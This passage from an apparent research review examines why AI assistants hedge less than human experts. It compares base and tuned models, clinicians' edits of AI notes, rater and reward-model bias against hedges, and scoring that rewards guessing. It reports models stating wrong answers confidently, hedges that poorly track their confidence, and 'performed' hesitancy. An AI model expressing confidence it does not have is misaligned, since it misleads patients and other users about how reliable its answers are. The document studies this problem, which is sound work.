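The medical trend is also harder to interpret because medRxiv only opened in 2019, so much of the period before ChatGPT fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, when medical preprints may have been unusual. Hubarava and Ineichen don't attribute any of the changes to AI, since translation software, editorial habits and fashion could also have contributed.

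Hedges and expressions of certainty were both more common in medRxiv abstracts than expected from their earlier trends. If AI tools were making all scientific prose more confident, hedging should have declined in medicine as well. Medical researchers may instead be commenting more often on how sure they are.

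## Do models reproduce the hedging of the texts they learned from?

Base models seem to copy the hedging of human writing fairly well when they continue a long passage of it. Assistant models copy it less faithfully, using some kinds of hedge less often than people do and others more often. There is little evidence about how models hedge when they answer short medical, legal or financial questions, and no one seems to have published an experiment testing whether the wording of professional texts in the training data causes the wording of the answers.

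### Hedging as a mixture of genres

A base model continues a text as similar texts in its training data usually continue. If a prompt looks like an exam question, the model will probably produce an exam answer. If it looks like the discussion section of a research article, the model will probably write more discussion. Most prompts could belong to several genres, so the expected hedging is a weighted average:

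chance of a hedge = sum over all genres of (probability of the genre given the prompt × hedging rate in that genre)

The hedging rate here is the share of answers to a question that contain a hedge. Suppose two prompts describe the same illness, one worded like an exam question and the other like a research article. The figures below are invented.

| Genre | Hedging rate | Probability given the exam-like prompt | Probability given the article-like prompt |
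|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Textbook | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Research article | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The formula gives:

- Exam-like prompt: (0.6 × 0.05) + (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.6) = 0.15
- Article-like prompt: (0.1 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.2) + (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.465

The same model would hedge about three times as often in reply to the article-like prompt, although the patient and the training data are the same. The imitation account therefore predicts that a model's wording follows the genre the prompt resembles rather than the average of the corpus.

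The hedging rate for one type of prompt can differ greatly from the corpus average. If exam questions made up 1% of the professional text in this example, textbooks 39% and articles 60%, the average hedging rate of the corpus would be 44%, but the exam-like prompt would still get a hedge only 15% of the time.

A genre as rare as exam questions can get a weight of 0.6 only if the prompt is very typical of it. By Bayes' rule, a genre's weight is proportional to its share of the corpus multiplied by the chance of finding such a prompt in that genre. In this example, the prompt would have to be 78 times as likely in an exam question as in a textbook, and 360 times as likely as in an article. "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?" could easily meet that condition, since hardly anyone writes it outside an exam. "I've had a sore throat for ten days. What is it?" might not, because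 it looks at least as much like a forum post. On Stack Exchange, answers contain more of the common hedges than questions do.

The formula is a simplification, because a model doesn't store a hedging rate for each genre, and the rate within a genre depends on the claim. For example, articles rarely hedge the statement that influenza is a virus.

The average also doesn't show how hedges are distributed across replies. Once a model has written "Answer: C", the rest of its reply will probably sound like an exam explanation. A model with an average of 0.15 would therefore give many replies with no hedges and a few with several, rather than spreading them evenly.

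Developers also train assistants on example conversations, which in effect form another genre with its own conventions. When someone types a question into a chat window, the assistant's answer probably resembles that genre more than any other.

### Llama 3 and human writing

The most useful figures come from *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts in six genres. They gave six models the first passage and had each write about 500 more words in the same style. They then compared these continuations with the human author's second passage, using the 8,290 texts for which every model produced a usable continuation.

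Two of the six models were base versions of Meta's Llama 3, and two were tuned versions of the same models. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, which are also tuned. All six date from 2024, so newer assistants may write differently.

The table gives each group's rates as a percentage of the human rate.

| Feature | Human rate per 1,000 words | Llama 3, base | Llama 3, tuned | GPT-4o and Mini |
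|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hedges", such as "almost" and "something like" | 1.3 | 89–92% | 62–67% | 50–63% |
| "Can", "may", "might" and "could" | 5.7 | 99% | 111–116% | 104–144% |
| "Seem" and "appear" | 0.7 | 99–105% | 128–140% | 131–179% |
| Amplifiers, such as "absolutely" and "extremely" | 2.1 | 85% | 40–45% | 46–63% |
| "If" and "unless" | 2.6 | 111–117% | 58–62% | 60–78% |

The base models are close to the human rate in every row, and the tuned models are further from it in nearly all of them. This is good evidence that base models can reproduce the hedging in the text they are given. It also shows that pretraining alone can't explain how assistants write, because the tuned Llama models had the same pretraining as the base ones.

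But the tuned models don't hedge less on every measure. The row labelled "hedges" covers a short list of phrases, most of which are approximators and are weak evidence of a writer's doubt. People used these phrases 1.3 times per 1,000 words, less than a tenth of Hyland's average for hedges in research articles. The next two rows contain several words that Hyland and other linguists count as hedges, such as "may" and "seem", and the tuned models used the words in those rows more often than people did.

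The first three rows add up to 7.7 per 1,000 words for people, about 7.5 for the base models and between 8.0 and 9.8 for the tuned ones. On this wider count, the tuned models hedge slightly more than people. The total is rough because it leaves out many hedges, such as "probably" and "suggest", and includes "can", which often describes an ability ("Penguins can swim").

Tuned models also used far fewer amplifiers, many of which are boosters. If these models sound too certain, it is probably because of plain statements rather than words like "absolutely".

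The last row may matter most for professional advice. The tuned models wrote "if" and "unless" about a quarter to two-fifths less often than people did, while the base models wrote them slightly more often than people. This is only weak evidence that tuning makes conditional answers rarer, because the texts include novels and television scripts, where "if" seldom introduces a condition on advice.

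These figures pool all six genres, so they are a weak test of the formula. A base model could match the human average while hedging too little in academic writing and too much in blogs. *Human-AI Parallel Corpus* (Reinhart, 2025) describes the public version of the data, which gives each passage's genre and the rate of each feature in it. Anyone could use this to calculate hedging rates for the academic texts alone, which come from open-access Elsevier papers. The corpus has no separate medical, legal or financial genre.

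The prompts were also unusually informative about genre. Five hundred words of a podcast transcript leave little doubt about the genre, so one weight in the formula is close to 1. A one-line question from a patient provides much less evidence.

### Overall style

Other studies comparing models with human writing across genres focus on overall style. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used a similar method with British and Czech texts. They write that the opening passage gives a model enough context to infer the style and continue it, which is essentially the mechanism in the formula.

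In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human continuations. Its average shift in style was about as large as the difference between the first and second halves of the original texts. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did well. In Czech, none of the base models tested worked properly, so the finding may depend on how much text in a language a model was trained on.

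Most of the models drifted towards dense, informational prose, but the scale used to measure this can't show whether they hedged less. The scale is one dimension of a framework by the linguist Douglas Biber, which combines many linguistic features into a few dimensions. Hedges are one of 23 features at the conversational end of this dimension, together with contractions, "I" and amplifiers. A model could therefore move towards the informational end by dropping its amplifiers while hedging as much as before.

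One comparison suggests that tuning affects some genres much more than others. Milička and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's chat version with a version that only continues a text. On two of the six dimensions, the two versions' styles differed mainly in fiction and hardly at all in journalism and academic writing. If hedges follow the same pattern, an average over all genres would overstate how much tuning changes professional prose. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of tuning, though, because OpenAI had tuned both versions.

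They also gave the chat version the long set of instructions that ChatGPT used in 2023, and its style changed considerably with no change to its training. This fits the idea that a prompt selects among styles a model already has, although the instructions evoked an assistant, not a professional genre.

Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) object in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* that asking a model to continue a long sample mainly tests its pretraining, since the sample already contains the patterns. Such tests are therefore well suited to checking whether models imitate their training texts, but they differ from ordinary use, where few people paste in 500 words of an article before asking a question.

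One study tested seven tuned models on research papers, how-to articles, news, stories and conversation, and measured how far the models' use of 67 linguistic features differed from people's. The prompts described the writing situation. For example, the researchers told a model that it was writing the introduction to a research paper and gave it the title and abstract.

Every model fell outside the normal range of human variation in every genre. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model, was closest to people in research papers and how-to articles, and Alibaba's Qwen models were closest in the other three genres.

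Adding up to three human-written examples to the prompt usually brought the models' writing only a little closer to the genre. Clear examples should have helped much more if the models were simply imitating the genre they recognised, so the wording of tuned models must also depend on something else. Hedges are only one of the 67 features, so this finding can't show whether the models hedged too much or too little. Nieth and colleagues also chart the average rate of each feature, including hedges, but the patterns they single out involve other features, such as longer words and more adjectives.

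### Advice and answers

A few researchers have compared models with people doing the same task, such as giving advice or answering a question. All the models were tuned.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports an experiment in which people trying to influence quiz-takers used hedging words roughly 40% more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 did. The word list came from Hyland, so it is closer to the usual meaning of a hedge than the short list in the Llama study. But confidence helps persuade people, so a model asked to win someone over may hedge less than one asked for medical advice.

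Instructions can have the opposite effect. In *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), models received a prompt to "engage honestly with uncertainty". Their texts had more markers of doubt (0.242 on the study's own scale) than one group of human texts (0.182) and fewer than another (0.283). A comparison between models and people therefore depends partly on the prompt.

Models may also leave out expressions of doubt that appear on no hedge list. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) counted one form of self-correction, as in "It's a cold, or rather a mild flu". In informal question-and-answer writing, Claude models corrected themselves this way far less often than people did, at a rate of 1.3 compared with 8.2. The difference is of only borderline statistical significance, and self-correction isn't the same as hedging. Still, one would expect a model that closely imitated forum answers to pick up the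 habit.

*"It is important to consult" a linguist* (Casal, Stewart and Windsor, 2025) is the comparison closest to professional advice. It compares how human experts and several versions of ChatGPT used verbs in their answers to 1,237 medical and 3,932 financial questions. The newer versions were more like the experts in their use of verbs.

The models' answers were less like the experts' in length. The experts' medical answers averaged 92 words, compared with 213 for the original ChatGPT and 462 for GPT-4o. In finance, the experts averaged 202 words and GPT-4o averaged 539. A model that fully imitated expert answers would presumably match their length, so something else must determine how long the models' answers are.

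Because the answers differ so much in length, whether the experts or GPT-4o hedge more could depend on whether hedges are counted per answer or per 1,000 words. Researchers could calculate both, since the questions and answers are public.

### Tracing stated confidence to training data

Comparing styles can show that a model's output resembles its training data, but not which texts caused the resemblance. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace a model's stated confidence to particular training examples. They mainly used OLMo models, whose developers publish the training data.

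Their method has five steps:

1. The model answers a question, then gives the probability that its answer is correct, from 0 to 1.
2. A keyword search finds ten training examples that resemble the question and answer ("content examples"). Another search finds ten that resemble the request for a probability and the number the model gave ("confidence examples").
3. For each example, the researchers calculate a gradient. This is the direction in which training would adjust some of the model's internal numbers to make it better at predicting that text. They also calculate a gradient for the model's whole exchange, including the question, the answer and the probability.
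4. They measure how closely each example's gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the exchange. A close match suggests that learning from the example helped the model produce the exchange.
5. They compare every content example with every confidence example, which makes 100 pairs per question, and add up the results over all the questions.

The final figure is a ratio:

ratio = pairs in which the content example matches better ÷ pairs in which the confidence example matches better

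A ratio above 1 means that texts about the subject outweigh generic texts about confidence. The researchers searched the pretraining data and the later training data separately.

| Model | Pretraining data | Later training data |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 |

For OLMo2-13B, the largest of the three, generic text about confidence seems to matter more than text relevant to the question. Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. In one case, when OLMo-7B was asked to name the genre of *Foxy Brown*, some of the most influential training examples were unrelated to the question but contained superficial cues such as the word "confidence".

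The differences look smaller as percentages. If there are no ties, a ratio of 0.75 means the content example wins about 43% of the pairs, and 1.12 means it wins about 53%. Two of the three pretraining results are slightly above an even split, and the other is moderately below it.

The researchers also repeated the calculation without the probability the model had stated. The ratios hardly changed: OLMo2-13B went from 0.75 to 0.74 and OLMo2-7B from 1.12 to 1.15. The researchers take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means that the ratio does little to explain why a model said 0.9 instead of 0.5, which is what one would most like to know about overconfidence.

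The study has further limits as a test of the imitation account. All the models were tuned, and they gave their confidence as a number, not in words such as "probably". The questions came from general question-answering sets, mostly trivia and science, with none specific to medicine, law or finance. The keyword search could miss relevant texts that used different words, and a medical article full of "may" would rarely count as a confidence example unless it resembled a request for a probability.

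Later stages of training changed the ratios but generally didn't move them across 1. Xia and colleagues suggest that pretraining may determine whether a model's ratio is above or below 1. They studied too few models to show that this is true in general, but the result is a reason to do a larger study.

### What doctors change in AI drafts

Doctors increasingly use software that listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note. The doctor then corrects the draft, so researchers can compare the AI's wording with the doctor's for the same patient.

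Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, studied 62,811 sections of ambient AI notes from the University of California's health system. They used a list of 536 terms to count hedges before and after clinicians edited the notes. In the passages that clinicians reworded, hedges rose from 6,990 to 10,381.

That is an increase of almost half, but the passages also became longer. Multiplying the published average lengths by the number of sections gives a rate for each kind of text:

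| Text | Hedges | Average words per section | Hedges per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wording that clinicians replaced | 6,990 | 3.8 | 29 |
| Clinicians' replacement wording | 10,381 | 5.45 | 30 |
| New sentences that clinicians added | 77,981 | 40.19 | 31 |

(The averages are low because they include the many sections in which clinicians reworded nothing.)

The rate of hedging barely changed when clinicians edited the AI text. They added hedges mainly because they added words, and their new sentences contained hedges at about the same rate as the AI wording they replaced.

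The direction of the edits is better evidence that the drafts were too certain. The researchers labelled each term on their list as making a statement more certain, less certain or neither. By this measure, 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 became more certain. The most common substitution replaced "likely" with "possibly", 71 times. Both words are hedges, so simply counting hedges would miss this change, though a patient might well notice it.

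The list also includes "or", "if" and "consider", which appear in several of the other common substitutions. Some of these substitutions may express real doubt, since radiologists use "or" to keep two diagnoses open, but others must be ordinary grammar.

The study can't establish whether the AI failed to imitate medical notes. The software's makers are unnamed, so nobody can check what their models learned from. The drafts also summarise a conversation, so if a doctor told the patient "It's a virus", the draft could accurately report a plain statement that the doctor later softened for the written record. Clinicians in earlier interviews described hedging partly as legal protection.

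A better test of imitation would compare unedited AI drafts with notes the same doctors wrote before they started using the software. If the models had learned their hedging from clinical notes, the drafts and the doctors' notes should contain hedges on similar claims at similar rates. The result would still apply only to notes for the medical record, which differ from answers to a patient's question.

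### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes the hedging in the training data and measures the effect on the model's answers. The closest is *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), which tested small language models without preference tuning. A model trained on classical Chinese texts expressed uncertainty in 8.3% of its answers about material like its training data and 3.5% of its answers about unfamiliar material. English GPT-2 models, trained on web text, expressed uncertainty in about 4% of their answers for both kinds of material. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia hardly ever did.

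The paper attributes these rates entirely to the conventions of the training texts. That is plausible, since encyclopedia articles contain few admissions of doubt, but the models also differed in language, and the researchers tested the Chinese model with a different procedure. No model was significantly more uncertain about unfamiliar questions, so if the models did copy the rate of hedging in their sources, they did so without learning when hedging is appropriate.

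A direct test would need pairs of models that differ only in the hedging of the professional texts they were trained on. Researchers could take a corpus of medical articles, textbooks, judgments and company filings and make a second version with most of the hedges removed. They would keep conditions such as "in patients under 50" or "in California", to test hedging alone. They would then pretrain one model on each version, with the same ordinary web text in the same order, and repeat the process several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

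Each model would answer the same professional questions presented in several forms, including an exam item, the start of an article, a forum post and a single line. The researchers would count hedges, conditions and alternative answers separately.

The formula predicts a distinctive pattern. Suppose they edited only the research articles, lowering the hedging rate there from 0.6 to 0.1, and left the exam questions and textbooks alone. With the weights from the earlier example, the results would be:

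| Prompt | Original articles | Articles with most hedges removed |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-like | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Article-like | 0.465 | 0.115 |

Hedging would fall sharply after the article-like prompt and only a little after the exam-like one. If it fell by the same amount after both, the model would have learned a general tone from the corpus rather than the hedging typical of each genre. If it didn't fall after either, the imitation account would be wrong even for base models.

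Removing hedges changes a text's claims as well as its tone. A model trained on "Drug A shortens migraine attacks" instead of "Drug A may shorten migraine attacks" might answer confidently because it had learned a different fact. To separate this effect from that of style, the researchers could remove hedges only from the articles on half of the diseases and ask the model about the other half. Any loss of hedging in those answers would have to come from style.

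Researchers could also make a third version of the corpus that keeps the original number of hedges but moves them from doubtful claims to settled ones. If a model trained on this version hedged just as often but in the wrong places, it would have copied both the frequency and the misplacement of the hedges. If it still hedged the doubtful claims, it would have some other source of information about what is uncertain.

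Training small models for this shouldn't be prohibitively expensive, since Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 of them to compare mixtures of rewritten and ordinary text. *Register Always Matters*, a 2025 study by Amanda Myntti and others that Nieth and colleagues cite, showed that the genres in the pretraining data affect a model's test scores. Measuring hedges in the models' answers would be a fairly small addition to such a study.

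Finally, the researchers could give each pair of models identical preference tuning and ask the questions again. If the difference in hedging remained, the wording of professional texts would help explain how assistants answer. Otherwise, those texts could explain the wording of base models but not of the assistants people use.

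## Does training after pretraining explain flat answers better?

Preference tuning probably explains missing hedges better than professional source texts do. Early tuned models hedged less than their base models, raters slightly preferred text without hedges, and medical disclaimers have disappeared from models' answers much faster than medical writing changes. But much of this evidence is old or indirect, and tuning explains missing hedges better than it explains missing conditions. Tuning may also work by favouring some of the genres a model learned in pretraining, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

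### From hedges to boosters

The main evidence for this rival explanation dates from 2023, when Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for *Relying on the Unreliable*. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers contained a hedge or a booster. With dozens of other prompts, most of which asked the models to express their certainty, 20% of answers contained boosters and 14% contained hedges on average. Answers with boosters were right 53% of the time and those with hedges 32%, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

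The researchers compared three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family to find out where the boosters came from. One was a base model, one had also learned from example responses, and one had gone through preference tuning. Only the preference-tuned model used more boosters than hedges. Meta's Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and tuned versions.

This suggests that the change happened during preference tuning, since learning from examples alone didn't produce it. But the three OpenAI models may have differed in other ways, and the Llama comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of later training. People who ask a model about a rash also seldom tell it to express its certainty, so the result is only indirect evidence about ordinary answers.

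### What raters and reward models preferred

Preference tuning often relies on a reward model, a separate model that learns from raters' choices and scores new responses. Developers train the assistant to produce responses with high scores. Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model on replies to questions about capital cities that included phrases such as "I think it's". They also searched four of the datasets used to train the reward model, in which raters had chosen the better of two texts.

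| Wording | Average reward score | Found in chosen texts | Found in rejected texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | | |
| Boosted | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedged | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% |

The reward model scored plain statements much higher than either alternative. This fits the flat answers of today's assistants quite well, because those answers are also mostly plain statements.

The raters' preferences were much weaker. If each comparison had one chosen and one rejected text, a text with a hedge won 47% of the time (4.47 ÷ (4.47 + 5.02)) and a text with a booster won 48%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters were biased against uncertainty but did not favor certainty.

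Even that may be too strong, because the raters compared different texts, not two versions of one text with and without a hedge. A hedged text may have lost because it was vague or wrong, and in the researchers' test the hedged answers were wrong more often than the boosted ones. To isolate the hedge's effect, someone would have to add "probably" to half of a set of otherwise identical answers and see which ones raters chose.

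The reward model's scores are also hard to reconcile with the raters' choices. The usual formula converts a difference in scores into the probability that a rater would prefer one response to the other. By that formula, a gap of 5.89 points means that a rater would choose the plain reply over the hedged one more than 99% of the time. The reward model may have exaggerated a slight preference, or its scores may be unreliable for such short replies. Hedging the name of a capital city is also a real fault if the answer is right, so the same model might have penalized a hedged diagnosis less.

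### Can such a small preference matter?

A preference of 47% to 53% could still have a large effect, because tuning applies it to every response. In a standard mathematical description of preference tuning, the model seeks high scores but pays a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If hedging is the only thing that affects the score, the result is:

odds of hedging after tuning = odds before × (raters' odds of choosing the hedged text)^(1/β)

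Here β sets the size of the penalty, so a small β lets the model change more. The raters' odds are 4.47 ÷ 5.02, or 0.89. Suppose a model hedges in 30% of its answers before tuning. After tuning, it would hedge in 28% with β = 1 but only 12% with β = 0.1.

By the same calculation, with β = 0.1, a model that used boosters in 20% of its answers would use them in only 10% after tuning. Tuning on the raters' choices should therefore produce more plain statements, and boosters would overtake hedges in this example only if the tuning were still stronger. Something else may have contributed to the reversal that Zhou and colleagues found.

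The small difference in the rating data can't establish that raters caused the overconfidence, but its size isn't a good reason to dismiss the idea. The comparison between base and tuned models is stronger evidence, though all of those models are long out of date.

### Models that mark down hedges

Developers now often use language models as raters, so it matters whether these models also rate hedged text lower. In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one in a more confident and a less confident style, with instructions to leave the scientific content alone. They then asked six models to review the papers.

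All six reviewers gave the confident version the higher score more often than the cautious one. The table shows the results for the three commercial models.

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% |

Average scores fell by only 0.1 to 0.4 points out of ten for these three reviewers. But with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% of the papers cleared the acceptance threshold only in their confident version, and 2.8% cleared it only in their cautious version.

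The researchers then changed the hedges and boosters separately. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores of all three models. Removing boosters had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant only for Claude. This matches the older finding that the bias is mainly against hedges.

The cautious versions, however, had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, about nine times the 1.5 in the original papers. A human reviewer might also mark down a paper with that many hedges, and some of the added hedges may have weakened the papers' actual claims. Reviewing a paper is also a different job from rating an answer to a patient. The experiment shows that current models can penalise hedges, but not that they do so when they rate medical answers during training.

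### Why accuracy scores reward a guess

Developers also want their models to do well on public tests, most of which give credit only for correct answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring teaches models to guess, much as it does students in an exam.

Suppose a model assigns option B a 40% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and any other response earns zero, choosing B scores 0.4 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer lost one point, choosing B would score 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, and "I don't know" would score higher.

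Tests that use a finer scale can have the same problem. *WildBench* grades replies to real users' requests out of ten and gives some credit for admitting uncertainty. But according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the *WildBench* rubric implies that "I don't know" should score below a fair answer with minor errors.

Under this incentive, "Probably B" normally scores the same as "B", but a reply such as "B if she is pregnant, otherwise D" may score nothing because the answer key accepts only one letter. Accuracy scores therefore help explain why models commit to one answer, and raters' preferences help explain why they state it without a hedge.

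Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how the most popular tests are scored, rather than adding new tests for made-up answers. Their argument concerns incentives in general, so it doesn't establish how much those incentives affect any particular model's behaviour. The imitation account could also still be partly right, since exam questions in the pretraining data also give examples of always choosing an answer.

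### Do current models hedge when they are unsure?

Hedges in recent models carry some information about whether an answer is wrong, which they would not if tuning had simply removed hedges at random. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, and unhedged answers 40%. However, about three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

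Some of the questions in that study left out a fact that the answer depended on, much as a patient might not mention their age or a tenant might not name their state. The models sometimes asked for clarification. When they attempted an answer instead, they noted the gap or stated what they were assuming in only 27 of 471 cases (5.7%).

Readers can learn even less from which hedge a model uses than from whether it hedges. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how often the new answers contradicted the sentence. For each phrase, they then averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that used it.

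These averages were close together, so a model's "perhaps" and "very likely" could stand for similar levels of confidence. The order of most models' phrases seemed roughly the same across question sets, but much of that consistency came from treating "no hedge" as one of the phrases. Without it, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39, where 1 means an identical order.

An earlier study, *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025), compared models' phrases with their accuracy instead of their internal confidence. It used seven question sets, including medical exam questions and a legal set. Within one set, answers with a phrase such as "fairly certain" were correct at a fairly stable rate. That rate shifted when the subject changed, so a user who learned what the phrase meant in medical answers couldn't rely on it in legal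 ones. The more accurate models were also more consistent, which is a reason to expect some improvement since then.

Later training can also bring a model's stated confidence closer to its internal confidence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, rewarded models for giving each sentence a confidence score that matched how consistently they repeated the claim. A second model then turned the scores into suitable hedges. Stated and internal confidence moved closer together on a wide range of questions, although the models trained on only one dataset. The result shows that training after pretraining can change how much confidence a model expresses. Because the second model added the hedges, the study doesn't prove that training alone would produce them.

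### Why comparisons with people disagree

Whether models hedge less than people depends on the task and on what researchers count. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, people hedged 40% more per word than the models, but the models wrote far more. Human persuaders averaged 14 words per question, compared with 70 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If people used 1.4 hedges per 100 words and Claude used 1.0, Claude would still hedge more per question, averaging 0.7 hedges compared with 0.2 for a person.

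The persuaders also had reason not to hedge, because they had to push one answer, often the wrong one. Emphatic words such as "absolutely" and "completely" predicted whether people followed their advice, but hedging did not.

*Saying More Than They Know* suggests the opposite, at least for one kind of hedging. In it, Asim Bakhshi compared 75 essays by models with 75 by human experts and 75 by other writers. He separated genuine markers of doubt, such as "might" or a reference to limited evidence, from "performed" hesitancy, which sounds thoughtful but doesn't qualify any particular claim. "This is a deeply complex question" would be an example of performed hesitancy.

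| Markers per sentence | Models | Experts | Other writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.242 | 0.283 | 0.182 |
| Performed | 0.114 | 0.057 | 0.058 |
| Both | 0.356 | 0.340 | 0.240 |

Only the performed markers were twice as common in the models' essays as in the experts'. When both kinds of marker are counted, the rates are nearly the same. The models also left the question open at the end of 24% of their essays, compared with 2.7% for the experts.

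The prompts included a request for honesty about uncertainty, which would encourage both kinds of marker. A language model did the annotation, and Bakhshi didn't formally check it against human readers. The difference between genuine and performed doubt is subtle, so the exact figures need caution.

The two results are compatible, since one task called for persuasion and the other for balance. A patient usually asks for neither.

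### Disclaimers that disappeared within months

The fastest documented change in models' caution is in their medical disclaimers, such as "I am an AI and not qualified to give medical advice". In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025.

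| Year of release | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The yearly averages make the decline look smoother than it was. The first figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. That accounts for most of the year's average, so most of the other models gave hardly any.

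Successive versions of one model provide better evidence. When the researchers asked GPT-4o what a mammogram meant, the May 2024 version included a disclaimer in 11.7% of its answers, the August version in 1.7%, and the November version in none.

Medical writing can't have changed that much in six months. Textbooks and journal articles don't contain the sentence "I am an AI", so professional texts are an unlikely source of the disclaimer. Something the developers did after pretraining most likely caused it to appear and then disappear, whether or not they intended the result. Sharma and colleagues say that outsiders can't identify the specific change because companies don't disclose how these features work.

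But a model can stop saying that it isn't a doctor and still write "This is probably a cyst." Sharma and colleagues also left out advice to consult a doctor, which may be more useful to a patient than a reminder that the model is an AI.

A newer audit, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health. A language model classified 85% of them as recommending a professional and 11% as containing a disclaimer. The first figure may be somewhat high, because in one sample human readers found such a recommendation in 74% of answers, while the model found one in 85%.

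The audit found no steady decline in disclaimers across developers. Twenty-one models gave them in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. Among answers to patients, the rate was 51% for the later Qwen 3.7 Plus and 4% for Qwen 3.8 Max. Such large differences within one company's models again suggest that decisions about later training explain the rates better than a change in the medical literature does.

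Rates from the two studies aren't comparable because the studies used different questions and ways of detecting a disclaimer. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its mental-health answers in the earlier study, but in 12% of its answers to patients in the newer one.

### Tuning as a choice among genres

The imitation account can fit most of this evidence if tuning changes which genres a model imitates. A base model has learned to write like a journal article, a textbook, an exam explanation and a forum post. Raters who prefer short, direct answers may push it towards the genres that are already written that way.

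In terms of the genre-mixture formula, tuning would change the weights and leave each genre's hedging rate alone. Take the invented rates used earlier, of 0.05 for exam questions, 0.2 for textbooks and 0.6 for research articles:

| | Exam question | Textbook | Research article | Chance of a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights before tuning | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.315 |
| Weights after tuning | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.165 |

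Hedging falls by almost half after tuning, although the model still writes each genre exactly as it did before. Pretraining would explain why the model can give flat answers, and tuning why it gives them so often.

Flathers and colleagues provide some evidence that models switch between ways of answering. They wrote each case three ways, as a clinician's terse notes, a relative's plain account and a patient's hurried, misspelled message. One case involved binge-eating disorder, for which US regulators have approved only one drug, lisdexamfetamine. The table shows how often models recommended it.

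| Question | Clinician | Relative | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What would you recommend?" | 92% | 36% | 18% |
| "Are there any medications you would recommend?" | 91% | 83% | 79% |

The models could name the drug to patients but seldom did so unprompted. They often gave clinicians doses and an order in which to try treatments, but told patients what "sometimes doctors" do. A clinician's notes resemble the start of a case discussion between colleagues, and a patient's message resembles a forum post, so a model that imitates genres would answer them in roughly these ways.

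Tuning could also produce the difference directly, if developers trained their models to be more careful with the public. The clinician's version also named the diagnosis, which alone could prompt a more specific answer. Since all 41 models are assistants, the audit can't separate these explanations.

It also complicates the idea that models leave out conditions. Of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) for generalised anxiety, 539 warned about dependence, set a time limit or said it wasn't the first choice. These are standard textbook conditions for the drug, whereas the conditions missing in *Wrong with Confidence* concerned the user's own question. A model that had learned from textbooks and exams would plausibly be good at giving the standard conditions but bad at giving those specific to the user's question, because such texts include the conditions on a treatment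 but rarely involve a reader who has left something out.

Tuning must affect how models write within a genre as well as which genre they choose. The tuned Llama models used "if" and "unless" much less often than people did, even when 500 words of human writing had already made the genre clear. Tuning also adds disclaimers that begin "I am an AI", which don't come from any professional genre.

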